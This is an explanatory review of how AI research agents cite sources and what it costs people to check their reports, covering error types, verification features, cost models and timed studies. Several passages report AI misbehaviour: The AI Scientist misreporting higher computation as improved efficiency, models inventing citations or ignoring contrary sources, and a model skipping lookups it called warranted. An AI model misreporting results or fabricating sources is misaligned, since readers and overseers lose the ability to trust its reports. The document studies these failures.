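# Designing AI research reports to be cheap to verify

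## What a reader has to check in an AI research report

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientists, describes these products as converging on a single loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) lists among their defining traits that they browse without a person directing each search, take a long time, and produce something more like a report than a chat reply.

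OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes one such product. The user states the question, edits a proposed research plan, and can interrupt the run to change its focus or sources. The finished report has a table of contents, citations or source links, a list of the sources used, and an activity history.

Many of these systems are closed, but *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) publishes the whole pipeline of a free tool that answers questions from the scientific literature. The tool retrieves up to 256 snippets and 20 abstracts, ranks them and keeps the best 50. A language model copies the relevant quotations word for word, sorts them under headings, and writes the report one section at a time from the quotations under each heading. An average report is about 2,400 words long and takes two and a half minutes to produce.

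OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a training page for users, advises them to review the underlying sources even though the report cites them, especially when a decision or publication depends on the result. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) attribute the effort of checking a report to tracing its claims rather than reading it. The reader has to work out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored, and where the evidence conflicts.

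### The steps of a check

Suppose a town council asks a deep research agent whether it can safely dim its street lamps after midnight. The report contains this sentence:

> Dimming street lamps after midnight does not increase road collisions.

Suppose a sentence in an AI research report ends with a link to a 90-page lighting survey by a county council. To check the sentence fully, a reader has to pick out the claim, find the source and the relevant passage in it, judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the source is reliable, and ask what the report left out.

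Picking out a claim to check can be hard because a single sentence often holds several. A claim here means one statement that a reader can judge supported or unsupported on its own. The reading interface in *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each cited sentence into separately testable claims. A claim also has to make sense outside its paragraph. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without first restating it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Few readers will check every claim, so they also have to choose which ones to check. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), peer reviewers said they look hardest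 at the citations that support a paper's main argument and let the background ones pass.

Finding the source may take one click, or it may fail because the link is dead or no catalogue lists the title. The reader then has to find the relevant passage, which may be anywhere in a 90-page survey. Sometimes that passage just cites another document. Kambhamettu and colleagues call this second-degree evidence, and the reader has to find and search that document too.

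Suppose a report claims that dimming street lamps after midnight does not increase road collisions, and cites the Ashdale survey. On page 41, the county's engineers wrote: "On village roads with a limit of 30 miles per hour, we recorded no increase in night-time collisions in the two years after dimming." To check whether a source supports a claim, Rashkin and colleagues propose putting "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary listener would accept the result. "According to the Ashdale survey, dimming street lamps after midnight does not increase road collisions" fails this test, or is at least doubtful, because the engineers wrote only about slow village roads.

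A cited source has to support the specific claim, not just share its topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, tells an AI checker that the page cited must support the specific proposition, whatever the case as a whole is about. Support can also be spread over several passages. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the running times of the three "Lord of the Rings" films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) support a total of 558 minutes, if the reader adds them up and knows that the trilogy consists of those three films.

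Software can attempt the steps up to this point. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI agent extracts a paper's most important cited statements, two others match each reference to a downloadable paper, and another checks the statement against that paper. The researchers tell this last agent to judge from that paper alone, so that it relies less on knowledge of the subject picked up during training.

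### Support and truth

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true, and the difference matters for nearly every measurement in this field. A sentence that faithfully reports the Ashdale engineers' collision count is supported by its source, but it is false if the engineers miscounted. A report can also cite the wrong survey for a correct fact, which leaves the sentence true but unsupported.

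Researchers who measure whether sources support a report's claims usually choose not to assess whether the sources themselves are reliable. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging factuality and leave source quality to other measures. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) assume that sources retrieved through Google are trustworthy and current "within reason", since testing that assumption may take domain expertise and a careful comparison of several sources. A system can therefore get a perfect score for support while repeating claims from bad sources.

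So the reader still has to ask how Ashdale counted, over how many roads, and whether a county that had already dimmed its lamps had a reason to favor the result. The last step, asking what the report left out, is the hardest because there is no passage to look up. The reader has to know the field or search it again.

Two common measures assess how well a report's citations support its claims. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence where the citation appears. Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose cited sources support all of their claims. A report can have high precision and low coverage. For example, suppose the sentence "Dimming cuts electricity use and does not increase collisions" has two citations, both to documents about electricity. Each citation supports the claim about electricity, so precision is 100 per cent,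 but neither supports the claim about collisions, so the sentence fails on coverage. For this reason, Worledge and colleagues regard coverage as the better guide to a user's concerns.

Time to verify is how long a person needs to decide whether the cited evidence supports a claim. Worledge and colleagues measure the time for each whole sentence and divide it by the same person's average for sentences built from quotations, so that slow and fast readers can be compared. The measure excludes time spent judging the survey's reliability or searching for missing studies, which is one reason a model of the total effort of checking needs more than this figure.

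A reader may finish quickly by accepting everything without checking it, so speed needs to be measured together with over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) pair over-reliance with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, and reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This definition fits a single yes-or-no recommendation better than a long text, because a language model's output can be partly correct, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. For a long text, it helps to count over-reliance claim by claim, so that someone who accepts a report with 38 sound claims and two false ones has over-relied twice.

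### What can be wrong

The crudest error is a source that does not exist. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, includes a report that cites a "Public Data Management Regulation" as authority. The title sounds official, but the benchmark's checks could not match it to any valid legal document. Each part of an invented reference tends to look right. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real journal names attached to titles that no index contains, and author lists made up of surnames common in the field. A reader won't catch such a reference by its appearance, but will usually catch it by looking it up.

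It takes more work to catch a citation to a real source that does not contain the claim. The Ashdale survey might cover electricity and burglary but never mention collisions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that a citation asserts both that the earlier work exists and that its content is as described, and a catalogue can show only that the work exists. Rasheed and colleagues trace many of these mismatches to agents retrieving documents by similarity of wording. A paper showing that a treatment works and a paper showing that it fails mention the same treatment and symptom, so both come up as matches.

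The mismatch may also be slight. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests automatic checkers using a list of 19 distortions, including swapping cause and effect, stretching a specific truth too far, mixing true with false, and presenting old information as current. The street-lamp sentence stretches a specific truth too far by turning village roads into all roads.

A quotation can be accurate word for word and still mislead when taken out of context. A report could quote the engineers as having "recorded no increase in night-time collisions" and leave out the opening words about village roads. Fang and colleagues describe a case with more serious consequences, a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic drugs. Other authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive,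 and most left out that it concerned only hospital patients and had no bearing on use at home.

Faulty inference from sound sources is harder to see, because each citation is accurate. Suppose the report correctly cites Ashdale on village roads and a traffic count showing that the town's ring road is nearly empty after midnight, then concludes that the council can safely dim the ring road. Neither source covers collisions on fast roads. Rasheed and colleagues describe a real case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. Its task was to reduce the computation used in training while maintaining accuracy. Both accuracy and computation increased, but the write-up presented this as improved efficiency.

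A reader cannot tell from a report's text whether it omits contrary evidence. For example, a neighbouring county may have dimmed the lights on its main roads and seen collisions rise, but the report may not mention this, either because the agent missed the study or because it retrieved the study and passed over it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has a category for the second error, "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias", in which an agent finds conflicting sources and relies on whichever appeared early or prominently instead of reconciling them. Audits can measure how often deployed products make each of these errors, and the rates differ a good deal between products.

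### One claim in five forms

Designers have proposed five features to make this checking easier. None of them helps much with the reliability step, which depends on knowing who produced a source and how. The features help with quite different parts of the remaining work, as a comparison of the street-lamp claim presented in each form shows.

An exact quotation puts the source's own words into the sentence:

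> Ashdale's engineers wrote that "on village roads with a limit of 30 miles per hour, we recorded no increase in night-time collisions in the two years after dimming".

Tying each claim to an exact span of source text in this way is called quote-level grounding. Software can confirm that the words exist in the survey, which exposes an invented source or quotation, and the reader can find the page with a text search. Judging support also takes less time because, as Worledge and colleagues observe, the reader no longer has to compare a rewording with the original and need only check that the quotation is not out of context. Matching the text does not check context. If the engineers added on page 42 that they had excluded three villages with broken counters, the quotation would still match. Matching also does not expose a bad inference in the next sentence or a missing study.

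A source excerpt leaves the claim in the report's own wording and shows a passage of the source next to it:

> Dimming street lamps after midnight does not increase road collisions. *Beside the text: the full paragraph from page 41 of the survey.*

In Scholar QA, clicking a citation opens a card that often shows the excerpts the system used. The reader can then find the source and the passage at a glance, and see immediately that the paragraph concerns villages. The reader still has to compare the claim with the passage. The system also chose where each excerpt begins and ends, so the card may leave out a qualification that appears one page later. It also doesn't show studies for which the report has no excerpt, and a conclusion drawn from several excerpts may not follow from any of them.

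An uncertainty label is a word, number or colour that states how confident the system is in a claim, or that the claim lacks a source:

> Dimming street lamps after midnight does not increase road collisions. *Confidence: low.*

A confidence label helps a reader choose which claims to check first. Scholar QA uses a simpler label, "LLM Memory", for text the model wrote without a retrieved source, and a reader can start with those passages. But a label isn't evidence for a claim, because the same system produces it and may get it wrong wherever it gets the claim wrong. If the agent had misread the survey, it might well have chosen the label "high", and a reader couldn't have found any of the five errors from that label. The label could even have steered the reader away from the sentence that most needed checking.

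A claim graph is a machine-readable map of claims, evidence and assumptions, joined by relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". One node of it might look like this:

> Claim 14 is that dimming after midnight does not increase collisions. Page 41 of the Ashdale survey supports it, and nothing on file contradicts it. It assumes that other roads behave like village roads. Claim 15, that the council can dim the ring road, relies on it.

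The graph separates each claim from its sentence and shows the reader what depends on it. That makes it quicker to judge support for a conclusion that draws on several sources, and it gives the reader a specific place to look for a faulty inference, here the assumption about other roads. Rasheed and colleagues want the graph to hold reasoning steps as separate nodes, so that a reviewer can ask which sources support a claim and how the agent resolved conflicts between them. However, a wrong "supports" link looks exactly like a right one, so a well-organized graph can still contain a misread source or a quotation taken out of context. "Nothing on file" means only that the agent recorded no contrary evidence.

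A replayable search log is a record of queries, results and pages read, complete enough for someone else to run or inspect the search again:

> Query: "street lamp dimming collisions village roads". 31 results. Opened: 1, 2 and 5. Not opened: 3, "Collisions after dimming on main roads".

Of the five, the log bears most directly on what the report left out. It shows that the query itself asked about villages and that the agent did not open the third result, a study of main roads. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) uses manual traces of a search agent's failed runs to separate cases where the right page never appeared in the results, cases where it appeared but the agent did not open it, and cases where the agent had the evidence and still answered wrongly. The log is little help in judging whether a source supports a claim, since an entry for page 41 is the same whether the agent read the page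 well or badly. Rasheed and colleagues add that logs record actions without the reasons for them, so the reader cannot see a faulty inference or why the agent left result 3 unopened. The log also omits any relevant study that none of its queries would find, but the reader can see the queries and try a different one.

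## Theoretical models of checking cost

In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that AI has upset a balance that science relied on. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, data and a lot of time, which kept out many unreliable papers. AI has removed much of that effort, but checking has not become easier to the same degree. Peer review and journal prestige worked as filters partly because bad papers took a lot of effort to produce. Ma argues that they now filter less well, even if every reviewer works as hard as before.

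The total effort needed to check papers is the effort per paper multiplied by the number of papers, and that number is growing fast. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, count 17,051 submissions to three large AI conferences in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025. They estimate about 74,000 for 2026, though they do not claim that AI caused all of the growth.

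Ma adds that every reader has to repeat the work of checking. An author works out the structure of an argument once, but each person who wants to check it has to find the central claims, the evidence for each one and the unstated assumptions. If twelve councillors each spend 80 minutes checking the report on street lamps, together they spend 16 hours on a document that the agent wrote in minutes. The total is this large only if several people do check, and it would be smaller if they shared their results.

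Ma blames much of this work on prose. An author has in mind something like a graph of claims that rest on one another, and writing flattens it into a single sequence. Authors leave out assumptions because listing them would be tedious, and they write phrases such as "it follows that" instead of specifying the link between two claims. They may also mention a limitation in one paragraph but not beside the claims it qualifies. For example, an author could write on page 3 that the Ashdale survey covered only village roads and on page 12 that dimming is safe. Each reader has to reconstruct the graph. AI-written text may never have had a worked-out argument behind it, in which case the reader has to build one. Ma proposes accompanying the paper with a "blueprint", a graph of its claims, but he says it is still a hypothesis that this would save checking time.

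### Would better AI remove the cost?

Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem on its own, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems even as the best ones improve. He also argues that checking is harder to scale than writing. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but somebody has to apply a better checker to each paper, and checking a complex claim is harder to parallelize than writing a plausible one.

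The point about paper mills applies less to someone reading a report from their own deep research agent, since that person can choose the agent and the checker. The choice of checker matters a great deal. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the strongest systems found 57 to 73 per cent of subtle planted errors, while reviewers built on open-weights models (models that anyone can download) found fewer than 5 per cent of even the blatant ones.

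Automated checks are easy to run in parallel. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that a simpler review cost 5.8 cents. If such checks were accurate enough to trust, the cost of checking could fall almost as far as the cost of writing.

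Their accuracy has also improved since the 2024 and 2025 studies that Ma cites. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of the errors. The full tool, which splits a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7 per cent. The best system in the benchmark's original study scored 21.1 per cent, but under a stricter grading rule, so the gap overstates the progress.

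Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, at about four cents per error, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue from an economic model that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI systems they check. Litvak's systems caught more errors together than any did alone, which suggests that their blind spots overlap only in part, though they do seem to overlap on missing information.

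*DeepFact* (2026) presents a checker that is 83.4 per cent accurate at judging whether claims in deep research reports are supported, compared with 69.1 per cent for the best earlier research agent and 58.5 per cent for the best conventional fact-checking software. Other kinds of claim are harder to check. No automated checker tested in *Peerify* (2026) exceeded 38 per cent accuracy on its 300 hand-labelled claims from peer reviews.

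False alarms also take people time to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a one-in-ten chance of including a critical error. Over ten runs, a person would have to sift through about 100 alerts to find one such error. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) tested software that checks manuscripts. A language model judged 379 of the software's top alerts and rated 14 per cent correct, 60 per cent false and the rest uncertain. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the system that caught 71 planted errors made 512 comments in all.

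Ma's claim about parallel running looks weak, at least for the machine's part of the work. His doubt about relying on better AI is more convincing for omissions and for the human time spent on alerts. How much that time matters depends on the number of alerts and how much harm a missed error would do.

### A simple cost model

A basic model of the cost of checking adds the reader's time to the harm from the errors that the reader misses:

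> Total cost = (claims checked × time per claim) + (missed errors × harm of each)

The two parts must be in the same unit to be added. Harm can be expressed in minutes, as the time someone later spends fixing the error, although the harm from a serious road accident can't sensibly be measured this way.

Suppose the street-lamp report contains 120 claims and the reader checks all of them. At 40 seconds each, this takes 80 minutes. If source excerpts cut the time to 30 seconds per claim, it takes 60 minutes. (These figures are only for illustration; the timed experiments give measured values.) If the reader catches the same errors either way, the excerpts save 20 minutes with no drawback. But suppose six claims are wrong, and the reader catches five of them without excerpts and only four with them, because one excerpt cuts off an important qualification. The excerpts are then worth having only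 if the additional missed error takes less than 20 minutes to put right. An error about night-time collisions could easily take a council longer than that.

Few readers will check all 120 claims. Suppose the reader picks 20 at random, which takes ten minutes at 30 seconds each. The sample misses all six wrong claims only if every one of them is among the 100 unchecked claims. The chance of that is

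> (100/120) × (99/119) × (98/118) × (97/117) × (96/116) × (95/115) ≈ 0.33

so the reader finds at least one wrong claim with a chance of about 67 per cent. This sounds better than it is. On average the sample contains only one of the six wrong claims and leaves five in the report. Finding one helps a lot if the reader then rejects the report or checks the rest, but much less if the reader corrects that claim and moves on. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the reader would need to check 47 claims. If only one claim in the report is wrong, a sample of 20 finds it one time in six, however much depends on it.

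The reader can use the same numbers to decide whether to check at all. One claim in 20 is wrong, so at 30 seconds a claim the reader spends ten minutes for each error found, and checking is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more time than that. At 40 seconds a claim, the threshold is 13 minutes and 20 seconds. This calculation treats all claims alike, so the result is always to check either everything or nothing. Real claims differ in how likely they are to be wrong and how much depends on them, so a feature that directs the reader to the claims most worth checking could save more time than one that speeds up every check.

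An automated checker might pick out the claims most worth checking. Suppose it judges both right and wrong claims with DeepFact's accuracy of 83.4 per cent. Among the 120 claims, it would flag five of the six wrong ones and about 19 of the 114 right ones. A reader could check those 24 claims in 12 minutes and find five errors, whereas 24 claims chosen at random would contain about one. At 99 per cent accuracy, the checker would flag only about seven claims. Accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to a new report, and the checker would not detect a missing study. Still, this calculation suggests that better automated checkers could remove much of the time people spend judging whether sources support claims, which is more than Ma allows in reply.

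### Time saved and errors let through

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) examines the trade-off between time and errors in more detail. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo proposes measuring two things when people do a task with and without AI. *Time saved* is the share of the unaided working time that the AI saves. *Excess escaped defects* is the share of finished work that contains a defect when people use AI, minus the share when they don't. An auditor looks for defects in both sets of work without knowing which is which. If AI saves time but lets more defects through, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task to get the *break-even defect cost*. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects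 in every 100 tasks has a break-even defect cost of 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool is worth using only if a defect takes less than that to deal with later.

Lijo applies this rule to an earlier experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. Those without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 per cent got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it averaged 26.2 minutes, but only 60 per cent were right. The break-even cost is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes per error. The same rule can compare reports with and without a design feature. In the street-lamp example, the excerpts saved 20 minutes and let through one extra error, so their break-even cost was 20 minutes.

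Lijo also models how long a sensible person should go on checking a draft. The draft has at most one important defect, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. Each extra minute of checking therefore finds less than the one before. Checking pays only if the draft's chance of having a defect is above

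> κ ÷ (cost of a missed defect − cost of repairing a found one)

With κ at five minutes, a missed defect costing 600 minutes and a repair costing ten, this threshold is about 0.85 per cent.

If drafts are worse than this, a person who knows the drafts' true error rate keeps checking until the chance of an undetected defect falls to 0.85 per cent, whether the drafts started at 5 per cent or 30. Better AI then makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making defects easier to find improves accuracy, because halving κ halves the threshold and therefore the share of defects that get through.

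This is a good theoretical argument for making reports easy to verify, though Lijo has not tested that prediction. It also implies that when the error rate is only a little above the threshold, easier checking makes it worthwhile to check for longer. A study that recorded only time could therefore find no benefit from a feature that reduced errors.

The argument depends on people knowing how often the AI is wrong. Someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are will check too little. In Lijo's model, with κ at five minutes and an error rate well above the threshold, that person saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the harm from the extra defects is included. Someone who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes.

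Lijo tested the effect of over-trust in an experiment, but the reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short briefs that gave nine financial figures for three companies, and could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. The prompt assigned three minutes to each lookup and ten hours to each error that got through. In one test, 30 per cent of the drafts contained a planted error. When Lijo gave the model this rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 per cent, it made no lookups on 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the prompt's times, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes later (22.5 per cent of the 600 minutes assigned to each missed error).

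Those minutes were hypothetical, and the experiment is not evidence about how people check. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so all the harm came from lines it never looked up. Warning the model to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

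People may also check too little because someone else bears the harm. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who weighs the effort of checking against personal losses from failure, which may be smaller than the employer's. In their model, a small difference in how well a worker can detect errors can determine whether the worker verifies AI work or accepts it unchecked. A feature that makes errors slightly easier to find might therefore change some readers' behavior completely and have no effect on others.

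The time a feature saves per claim is therefore a poor measure of its value unless someone also counts the errors readers miss. At Lijo's rate of ten hours per error, one extra missed error would cancel a saving of 20 minutes on each of 30 reports.

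## Timed experiments on exact quotations

Three experiments from 2023 and 2024 timed people checking text built on exact quotations or something close to them. All three found that this saved time, but they compared different things, and only one planted errors to measure how many of them people caught. Quotation is still an unusual way for AI systems to present evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the research, found that it emerged only in 2024 and that very few studies had explored it.

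### How a system builds in quotations

One method is to choose the evidence before writing. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) split the work into three steps. A language model copies the relevant passages from the source documents, sorts them into one group for each planned sentence, and then writes the sentences one at a time, using each group's passages and the sentences it has already written. The passages behind a sentence become its citation, so the system doesn't have to look for evidence afterwards.

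A model may alter a passage while copying it, so the software searches the source documents for the exact characters of each passage (string matching) and drops any passage it cannot find. For example, the Ashdale engineers wrote "night-time collisions", so the match would fail if a model quoted them as writing "we recorded no increase in collisions". Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a version in which the software limits the model's word choices during copying so that it can only reproduce text from the source.

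In this method the finished sentences are still in the model's own words. Worledge and colleagues put quotations into the answer itself. They gave GPT-4 source snippets, told it to answer using word-for-word quotations, and then used string matching to link the quotations to the snippets. They generated each answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. In the answers they kept, 82 per cent of the words were quoted, and the average quotation was 14.5 words long.

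Another option is for the model to point to a passage and for software to copy it. The programmer Simon Willison describes Matt Yeung's version, Deterministic Quoting, in which the model cannot change the quoted words. Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a deployed example. The software divides each document into sentences, and the model indicates which sentences support a claim. The software then extracts the cited text and gives its location as a range of characters in a plain text file or a page number in a PDF. The feature cannot cite scanned PDFs without extractable text.

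An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* promised that every citation would point to a valid place in the documents. It also reported that, in evaluations, the citation feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotations. Both are Anthropic's claims about its own product. The first is plausible given the design, but the second needs independent testing. The feature doesn't guarantee a citation for every extracted value, so Anthropic tells developers who use it to extract data to check that each value has one.

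The alternative to these methods is to write first and look for support afterwards. Worledge and colleagues tested a system in which GPT-4 answered without any sources and Google's Vertex software then searched for snippets to support each sentence. Only 43.4 per cent of the sentences had full support. In about two-thirds of the wrong citations they examined, the passage merely shared keywords with the sentence. Some claims also need two sources together. A claim about someone's maternal grandfather, for example, may need one source that names the mother and another that names her father. Software that tests one passage at a time will reject both, and testing every combination takes too much computation.

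Other results are more favorable to citing afterwards. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), systems that added citations after writing scored between 0.62 and 0.78 for coverage on one set of questions, while those that cited as they wrote scored between 0.27 and 0.37. But the example in one of the paper's prompts cites a whole Wikipedia page, so the reader would still have to find the passage.

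*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scored models separately on identifying documents and exact passages. When Qwen, an open-weights model, added citations afterwards, its passage score rose from 6.18 to 24.23 out of 100, but its document score fell from 58.08 to 49.25. For Gemma, also an open-weights model, the passage score fell and the document score rose. Adding citations afterwards is therefore not clearly better or worse in general. Both models scored much lower on exact passages than on documents.

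### Quotation, paraphrase and free text

Worledge and colleagues ran the most detailed of the three experiments. They placed answers on a scale according to how far they depart from their sources:

- A list of snippets gives passages from the sources and nothing else.
- A quoted answer joins exact quotations with as few other words as possible.
- A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations but conveys exactly the same information.
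- An entailed answer can leave things out and draw conclusions, provided that they follow from the quotations.
- A free-text answer (the researchers call it "abstractive") can also add claims that have no source.

One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations, two naming the directors and two giving their nationalities, with no stated conclusion. The paraphrased answer was also four sentences long. The entailed answer was a single sentence saying that they did not, and that one director was Argentine and the other British.

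GPT-4 produced the paraphrased, entailed and free-text answers by rewriting the quoted ones. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with Vertex and Google's Gemini as it was in August and September 2024, for a total of seven systems. The 480 questions came from four sets: real Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that required combining facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. Thirty-one Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a screening test checked the answers. No worker checked citations for the same question in more than one form, since familiarity with the sources would have made the second check faster.

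A worker saw one sentence of the answer at a time, next to the cited source text with the relevant passages highlighted. A timer ran until the worker decided whether the sources supported everything in the sentence. The times therefore exclude finding the source and the passage, which can take much of the effort of checking an ordinary report. Workers were also told that they could trust every quotation to be word for word. That was reasonable because string matching had already checked the quotations, but readers of a report with unverified quotations would have to check the wording as well.

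Sentences in paraphrased answers took over 40 per cent longer to verify than sentences in quoted answers. This is the study's clearest result, because the two forms are meant to convey the same information and were almost equally long. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took about three times as long as quoted ones, but workers also had more to read, because each cited sentence had 3.14 citations on average, compared with 1.19 in quoted answers. The number of citations can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's cited sentences had only one each and still took longer to check than those in any of the answers built from quotations. Bad citations may take longer to judge, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the time also rose along the scale when the researchers counted only sentences with full support.

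The more freely the answers were worded, the less well they were supported. The last column of this table shows the share of examined sentences that were inadequately supported, calculated from Worledge and colleagues' counts.

| Form of answer | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 11% |
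| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 15% |
| Free text, rewritten from quotations | 38 | 1.75 | 24% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 57% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 83% |

Unsupported sentences were also easier to notice in quoted answers, because about two-thirds of them had no citation. In entailed answers, about two-thirds of the unsupported sentences had citations that supported part of the sentence, so a reader has to check each citation to find what is missing.

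Workers nevertheless found the freer answers more useful. They rated usefulness from 1 to 3, and Worledge and colleagues report that ratings were over 200 per cent higher for GPT-4 with Vertex than for lists of snippets. They presumably rescaled the scores, because a rating on that scale can rise by at most 200 per cent. Quoted answers were better than lists of snippets, but many were too long. Among the low-rated quoted answers to questions that required combining facts, about half gave the premises without the conclusion. Most of the low-rated ones for third-graders were in an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". The entailed version received the top usefulness rating in 89.6 per cent of cases where the quoted answer did not.

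Workers rated how useful an answer seemed, without necessarily knowing whether it was true. The answers from GPT-4 with Vertex seemed useful even though more than half of their sentences lacked full support. Readers who judge a report by how well it answers the question may therefore be least suspicious of the reports that most need checking.

The experiment provides little evidence about how many errors people miss, because the researchers didn't plant any errors for workers to find. The researchers made spot checks, but the same workers supplied both the times and the judgments about whether sentences were supported. If workers wrongly approved some quoted sentences because the quotation marks reassured them, those sentences would count as both quick to verify and well supported.

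### Time per sentence and time per answer

Comparing checking time per sentence favors quotation when one entailed sentence can replace four quoted ones. If each quotation about the film directors takes 10 seconds to check and the entailed sentence takes 25, the entailed sentence takes two and a half times as long as one quotation but less time than all four, which take 40 seconds.

The counts in the study give a rough idea of how much this matters. Each worker received equal numbers of quoted and entailed answers, and the researchers counted 1,381 sentences in the quoted answers and 776 in the entailed ones. If the number of answers behind these counts was about the same, then

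> time for an entailed answer ÷ time for a quoted answer ≈ (776 ÷ 1,381) × r ≈ 0.56 × r

where r is the time for an entailed sentence divided by the time for a quoted one. Entailed answers would take longer overall only if r were above about 1.8.

In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues also compare how long whole answers took to check. Entailed and free-text answers took about as long as quoted answers or longer, even though they had far fewer words. Paraphrased answers took longer than their place on the scale would suggest, probably because they have about as many words as quoted answers but lack the exact wording that makes quotations easier to check. These results are noisier than the times per sentence. They also include only answers in which every sentence had a citation, and the free-text answers that meet this condition may be the easiest to check, which would make free text look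 quicker to check than it usually is.

The time per sentence in seconds, given in the appendix, also rises along the scale, so the adjustment for fast and slow readers didn't create the pattern.

For someone who checks only a few important claims, the time per sentence matters most, and quoting those claims should help. For someone who checks everything, quotation saves time over paraphrase but saves little, possibly none, over a short entailed answer. The entailed answer also leaves the reader less to work out. With the quoted answer about the films, the reader has to infer that the directors come from different countries, and the experiment did not time that step.

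Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the most important claims and paraphrasing the rest, as journalists do. A report on street lamps could quote the engineers on collisions and summarize the survey's figures on electricity. This seems a sensible compromise, but they didn't test it, and a system would first have to recognize which claims are important.

### Shorter citations and linked numbers

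Slobodkin and colleagues timed people checking whether citations fully supported a text. They compared their method with one that cites whole documents, both using Google's Gemini model. Their method cut the average time from 47 seconds to 22 for summaries of several documents, and from 59 seconds to 35 for answers to questions.

Both systems wrote in their own words, so this saving comes from having less source text to search. In the question-answering task, the evidence for a sentence averaged 48 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,153 for whole documents. Worledge and colleagues gave workers highlighted passages for every kind of answer, so they measured a different saving. The two savings might add up if a system both quoted a source and directed the reader to the relevant passage, but neither experiment tested this.

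With shorter evidence, the share of sentences that people judged fully supported rose from 87.6 to 94.4 per cent in the question-answering task but fell from 89.3 to 79.9 per cent in the summaries. Of the 109 sentences that people judged unsupported, about 42 per cent had partial support. The missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or the one next to it, so selecting passages too tightly can make a sound claim look unsupported. Readers can find these details by opening the document, but the experiment didn't include the time that takes. It also had no seeded errors, so it can't show whether people who saw less of the source missed more mistakes.

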